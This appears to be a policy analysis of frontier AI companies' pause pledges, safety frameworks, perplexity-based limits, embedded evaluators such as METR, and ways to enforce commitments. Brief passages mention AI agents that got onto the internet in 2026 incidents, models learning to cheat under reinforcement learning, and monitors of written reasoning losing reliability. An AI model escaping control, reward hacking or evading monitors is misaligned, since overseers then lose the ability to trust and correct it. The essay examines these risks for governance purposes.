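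Anthropic's attempts to define a trigger for automated AI research show how hard precise wording can be. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of its safety framework, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress takes one, for reasons probably related to AI doing the research. If a developer normally triples its computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

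METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't establish that the company crossed its threshold. METR looked at well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall capabilities. Current progress must be compared with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each qualification is reasonable, but each also gives the company another reason to conclude that it has not reached the threshold.

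A pledge needs both a length and an exit condition. Anthropic's 14-day wait has only a length, so it ends even if no one has learned anything about the model. A pause with only an exit condition could last forever, so the company would face growing pressure to declare the condition met.

The amendment clause deserves the most attention because a company can use it to undo all the others. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Between September 2023 and July 2026, the company issued nine versions of the policy, five of them within five months. A law such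 as California's SB 53 can hold a company to its published framework, but the company still writes the framework.

A pledge can name the decider, the minimum length and the notice period, and still leave the decider free to replace a test that has gone out of date. Medicines regulators work in roughly this way. Anthropic gave a good reason for keeping tests flexible when it dropped its prespecified ones in 2024, explaining that such tests could miss new dangers or stop a model that posed none. That reason doesn't apply to the other clauses.

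### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in 2023 that fills in many of these clauses for a whole industry. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
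2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same activities with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
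5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold. To pass, a model might have to face harder and more varied tests than those it failed.

Pausing alone is unattractive because a company that finds a danger hands its lead to its rivals. The third step addresses this by having the rivals stop too. But Alaga and Schuett point out that if there are several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause for everyone to catch up. A developer that is ahead has a reason to test its models less rigorously, to avoid a pause.

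They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
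| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all of them hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Of the versions of pausing that Alaga and Schuett consider, voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, but they like it least because a developer can run its tests in a way that keeps the model below the threshold. A pausing agreement is legally binding, but a developer could ignore it and pay the fine, and a contract between competitors to stop work may breach competition law. Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. But a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, and they expect companies to hesitate to give one auditor that much discretion.

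Alaga and Schuett do not specify what result counts as failing or which models count as similar, and the scheme depends heavily on both. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but such broad agreement is easier to get when "sufficiently" is left undefined.

### Safety frameworks as if-then pledges

A safety framework applies the same idea to one company. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards, including protection against theft of the model. The remaining part is a pause clause, which covers what the company will do if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Without this clause, the company has a plan for becoming safer but hasn't promised to stop.

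Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a pause clause. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards but loosened the testing around it. It began re-testing models after every six months of improvements instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Having to make a positive case for safety could be stricter than passing a fixed test, but Anthropic also judged whether its own case was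 good enough.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached it, because it said dangerous capabilities don't develop in distinct levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The reasons may be sound, but a company that relaxes a requirement about a week before it takes effect can't expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust.

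### What happened to the promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In it, Anthropic separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

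For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends much more than it commits to do itself. Once AI can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and publish reports on the risks, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

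Anthropic cited a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The image is apt because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would want to change his mind. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

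Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

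Neither situation covers a careless rival close behind, which is when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Since April it has noted that it may pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Its November delay, which it presented as its own choice, fits that wording better than it fits either promise.

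Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, an honest account of what it will do is more useful than a promise it expects to break. But it withdrew the promise before any model had tested it, so nobody will find out whether the company would have stopped.

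Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on what its rivals did. It wrote in its revised Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the change in requirements publicly, checked that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

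Google DeepMind changed its pledge even earlier, in February 2025. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model neared a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready, although the company could take other precautions instead. The 2025 version recast the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. The company argued that the public would benefit only if all the relevant developers had similar protection.

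All three companies made the same move within about a year, but their clauses differ in what happens when the facts are unclear. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until a rival does something specific and visible, so they remain in cases of doubt. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it has promised nothing. Google DeepMind named no event that would settle the matter. OpenAI's clause handles this best, although OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

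### Perplexity as a common limit

If companies adopted common limits, their pledges would not need clauses about rivals, but the companies would have to agree on what to measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They favored perplexity as the measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

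Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, so the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

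OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), though he does not know what they will be.

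Pachocki (2026) argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because most of a model's intelligence, in his view, comes from learning to predict text, and later training mainly harnesses it. The measure also works no matter how much of the research AI is doing, and it can quickly reveal a change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and under five months at the second. Unlike a limit based on dates, a limit based on capability would bind sooner as progress sped up.

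Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but disputes its use as a limit. OpenAI's own models bear out his point that loss takes no account of later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures, where a higher score on Anthropic's capability index means a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
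|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. Both comparisons count against any limit that relies on loss alone.

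Kaplan also argues that a developer could shift the number by changing its training mix or the format of the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

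Scores can mislead even when no one cheats. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim notes, which lowers the loss per token. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would correct this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard. But each company would still be testing its models on its own secret code. The companies could solve that by giving an outside evaluator a common set of text that none of them had seen.

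The objection with the most serious consequences is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". He has a point, because a model can learn to get those results by cheating. Companies could then keep to the limit and still end up with models that are harder to trust.

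Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to combine loss with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they will sometimes give conflicting results, and a company that is free to weigh them can rely on whichever is most favourable. A rule that crossing any one limit starts the pause would prevent this, but it would cause more false alarms.

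A pledge must define its exit condition as carefully as its measure. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Those monitors are becoming less reliable as models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A company could build something new and call it a successor, so the pledge also needs a test for whether the milestone has been met. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before using new models. Those limits depend less on the science of evaluation, because an inspector can count chips and days without judging how dangerous a model is.

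## How outsiders can check that a company has slowed down

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It slowed some of its work in the autumn without waiting for them, so its rivals and the public now have to decide whether to believe it. In the two-company game, restraint depends on the chance of detecting a breach. That chance varies with the stage of development a company has stopped and with whom it lets inside.

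### What a pause looks like

Anyone can see that a company has stopped releasing models. Pretraining leaves traces in computing records, but normally only the developer and the owners of its data centres can read them. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping a finished model from its own researchers.

| Stage | From outside | From inside | Evidence that it is more than a gap in the schedule |
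|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Nothing at first; perhaps slower gains months later | Cancelled experiments; researchers on other work | Research plans from before the pause |
| Pretraining | Little, since the data centres stay busy | No large training job in the computing records | An earlier start date and chips already set aside for the run |
| Internal use | Nothing | Staff cannot open the new model | The model was ready, and staff would normally have had it by then |
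| Release | No new model on sale | A finished model waiting | A longer wait than for earlier models |
| Sale for a given use | Public contracts; complaints from refused customers | Sales records | A willing customer whom the company turned away |

Even an insider can mistake a gap in the schedule for a pause, because telling them apart requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done. The best evidence therefore dates from before the announcement. Anthropic says that delaying its next pretraining run let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That work sounds useful, but the company could also have done it during a gap. An October training plan that scheduled the run for November would be more convincing.

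A slower pace is harder to check than a stop. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. To confirm that, an inspector would need to know how fast each company had been moving and what it had planned to do next.

### Records of computing use

A large training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software that shares out the chips logs which job ran on which ones and for how long, and an auditor can work out the size of a run from those logs. Suppose a job used 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is:

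50,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a company pledged to start no training run larger than its last one, an auditor could check the pledge by calculating how many operations each large computing job used.

Records are better evidence if someone other than the developer keeps them. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which need their own records for billing. But both companies have also invested in Anthropic, so neither is disinterested. Satellite pictures and electricity use can indicate how much computing power a data centre has, but the chips use electricity whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

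In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later test whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of the run. The scheme would need changes to the chips and a register of their owners, so it suits an agreement between governments better than one company's pledge.

A company can also share its internal data with outsiders. Anthropic gave METR data on the computing power it used for each kind of training, according to METR's account in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Weekly updates of this data would show whether a large training run had started. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, outsiders would also need logs of who used which model and when.

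### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

In an audit, an outside firm compares what a company did with a written standard. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. But Cotra, who works at METR, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

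Incident reports help outsiders judge whether a company should have paused. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The definition is narrow. For example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so several 2026 incidents in which agents got onto the internet without hurting anyone may not have qualified. The state will publish only summaries that don't identify the company.

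Employees can see every stage, including the ones that outsiders can't detect. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a company passed off a gap in its schedule as a voluntary delay, an employee who knew might have neither to report. Federal law also protects employees who report that a listed company has deceived its investors, and Anthropic's employees gained this protection when its shares began trading in November. Even with these protections, reporting a company can end an employee's career.

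### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. ABC News reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

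Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News reported no start date, evaluator or terms for OpenAI's version. METR has worked with OpenAI before, and says on its website that it carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. An investigation after an incident does not give evaluators the continuing access that Altman promised.

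Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

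Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's work that autumn showed what a reader with inside access can add. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less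 than two".

The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is one of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the private figures, outsiders would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's answer.

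### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

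Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. It included unreleased models, dating them from the day most employees could use them.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. Considering all the evidence, including some it could not publish, most of the team estimated that the pace had about doubled, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

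METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled and the other 20% came from causes such as hiring, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to messier work.

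These margins are too wide to confirm a short pause from test scores. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, so even if Anthropic made no progress in that time, its pace for the year would fall only from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the old one, well inside METR's interval. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Someone checking a six-week delay would do better to find out whether the training run had started.

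### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and these examiners have much broader powers than METR.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
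| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Can the company send them away? | No | Yes |
| What they can see | Any of the bank's records, by law | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see |
| What they can publish | Very little about a particular bank | Their conclusions, subject to redactions |
| What they can order | An end to unsafe practices; fines; limits on growth | Nothing |
| Who pays | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | METR's donors, with free AI use from Anthropic |

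A regulator's limit on a bank's growth is the closest banking equivalent to a slowdown. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The limit lasted until June 2025, when the Federal Reserve decided that the bank had improved its controls enough. Wells Fargo could not make that decision itself, whereas Anthropic can declare its own exit condition met in January.

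Bank supervisors have the power to make banks fix problems, but they have still failed badly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been slow to grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and had then not made it fix its problems quickly enough. An evaluator without that power depends even more on the company's willingness to listen.

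About 110 examiners from two regulators worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the New York Times reported, but none sat in the investment office where traders lost more than $6 billion that year. A team of six outside inspectors at an AI company with thousands of employees will have to choose what to watch. The choice is fairly easy for a pause, because a few people control the large training runs and access to new models.

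Working inside a company can also make examiners reluctant to challenge it. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve commissioned a review of its supervision. David Beim, the finance professor who led the review, found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. Bank regulators now limit this deference by moving lead examiners to another bank every few years. METR could do the same, although it has far fewer people to rotate.

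### The limits of METR's role

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic also chose METR and can end the arrangement. No law requires Anthropic to maintain the access that Nolan (2026) described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

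In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk was very low. The review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but METR has not yet had to tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, which would be harder. It could do so more easily if someone other than Anthropic appointed it. Outside certifiers in the chemical industry have a similar weakness when the companies they inspect hire them. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could fix this if the law also stopped companies from choosing their own evaluators.

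Confidentiality is a more immediate problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic could redact anything from that assessment that was not already public, so the narrower categories it announced in October should be an improvement. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version. This is a sensible compromise because legislators could test METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

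Some secrecy is reasonable, because an evaluator that works with several developers holds information that thieves would want. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive information. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and others later tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

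METR also cannot stop a training run. It can publish its findings, but its assessment appeared 12 weeks after the work began, and a six-week pause could start and finish in that time. It could confirm a pause's start date much faster, in a short notice that revealed little about the model. Giving METR the power to halt work would be more effective, but a small, unelected nonprofit would then be making a decision that affects everyone. A public authority has a better claim to that power, and could draw on METR's findings when deciding whether to use it.

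The shortage of qualified people will get worse if OpenAI and others keep their promises, because each company will need a team and all will compete for the same experts. Access is also of limited use to people who do not know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But an ordinary auditor with the right records could confirm that no large training run began before January, leaving METR's specialists free to examine whether Anthropic's safeguards justify starting one.

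## What makes a company pay for breaking its word

An evaluator who catches a company breaking a pledge can publish the finding, but the company loses nothing unless somebody acts on it. A penalty deters cheating if its size, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds what the company would gain. Suppose starting a training run six weeks early is worth $500 million to a company, and outsiders have a one-in-four chance of discovering and proving the breach. The penalty would have to be more than $2 billion. Most penalties a developer faces today are smaller than that or unlikely to be imposed.

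### Staff and customers

Employees and customers can punish a company by leaving, without having to prove anything first. Amodei thinks these market forces are very strong. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

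Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that it can mislead rivals. Job candidates at Anthropic have to show that they fit in, so they may praise a practice they care little about, and rivals will then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", and if so, getting rivals to match them achieves little.

Amodei's account is about rewards for adopting a good practice, but the events of February 2026 suggest that customers may not leave when a company abandons one. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind and refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Customers rewarded the refusal, which was front-page news, but seem hardly to have noticed the withdrawn promise. Anthropic's revenue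 grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That was slower than before, but Mowshowitz blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'.

Staff can probably do more than customers to hold a company to its word, because they are hard to replace and know what it promised. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later the leaders of four developers endorsed a slower pace. The summer's hacking incidents had already put them under pressure, so it is unclear how much the resignation contributed.

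*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic, now worth $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it. The split did not stop the company from selling shares to the public in November. The sale may change how staff behave. Employees who can sell their shares can better afford to resign in protest, but those who still hold shares lose money if their protest lowers the price.

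### Boards, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, Anthropic says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

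The people the company affects cannot enforce that duty. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, and they must own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Two per cent of a $1 trillion company is $20 billion, so Anthropic's listing cut the stake needed to sue from $20 billion to $2 million, which a wealthy activist could afford. Winning would still be hard, because directors are protected if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that read a report on the risks and then voted to resume training early would probably meet that standard.

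Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act without going to court. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, and the company tries to ensure that they have no financial stake in it. They hold a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, so they could dismiss directors who had let the company break its word. But their task is to help the company balance its goals, which is different from enforcing its pledges, and they did not prevent it from withdrawing the promise to stop.

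The founders also have a special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. It held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI confirmed this power in commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before they allowed the restructuring. Elected officials therefore have some influence over OpenAI that they lack over Anthropic's Trust. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on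 the company's board at the time of the restructuring, and stopping a release does not stop the company from using a model it has already deployed internally.

Investors create pressure in the opposite direction. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees, and trading was due to begin on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Those investors can't vote out the board, because the Trust chooses most of its members and the founders control the vote on the rest. But they can sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder for the company to raise money.

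Anthropic may face more pressure from its bills than from its shareholders. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds before the share sale at $131 billion. Those funds and the proceeds of the sale together cover about a quarter of the commitments. Most of the rest has to come from customers or new investors, and Anthropic might struggle to get that money if it stopped improving its models for a year.

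As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic also told investors that it would let in evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. Five weeks later, just after its shares began trading, it announced the six-week delay on its own. Being listed has evidently not ruled out a short pause, but a long one would contradict much of what Anthropic told investors.

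OpenAI has avoided some of this pressure for now by deciding not to list its shares in 2026. But its private investors also want a return, and an unlisted company doesn't have to publish the filings that let outsiders compare what it tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

### Deceiving consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices, but it doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

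The FTC has used this power against broken promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In a 2004 settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and fine it for violating the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it.

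This law is hard to apply to a pledge to pause. Most people subscribe to Claude for help with their work, and the FTC would have to argue that Anthropic's training schedule affected their decision to subscribe. It would have a better case against a company that advertised its restraint to customers.

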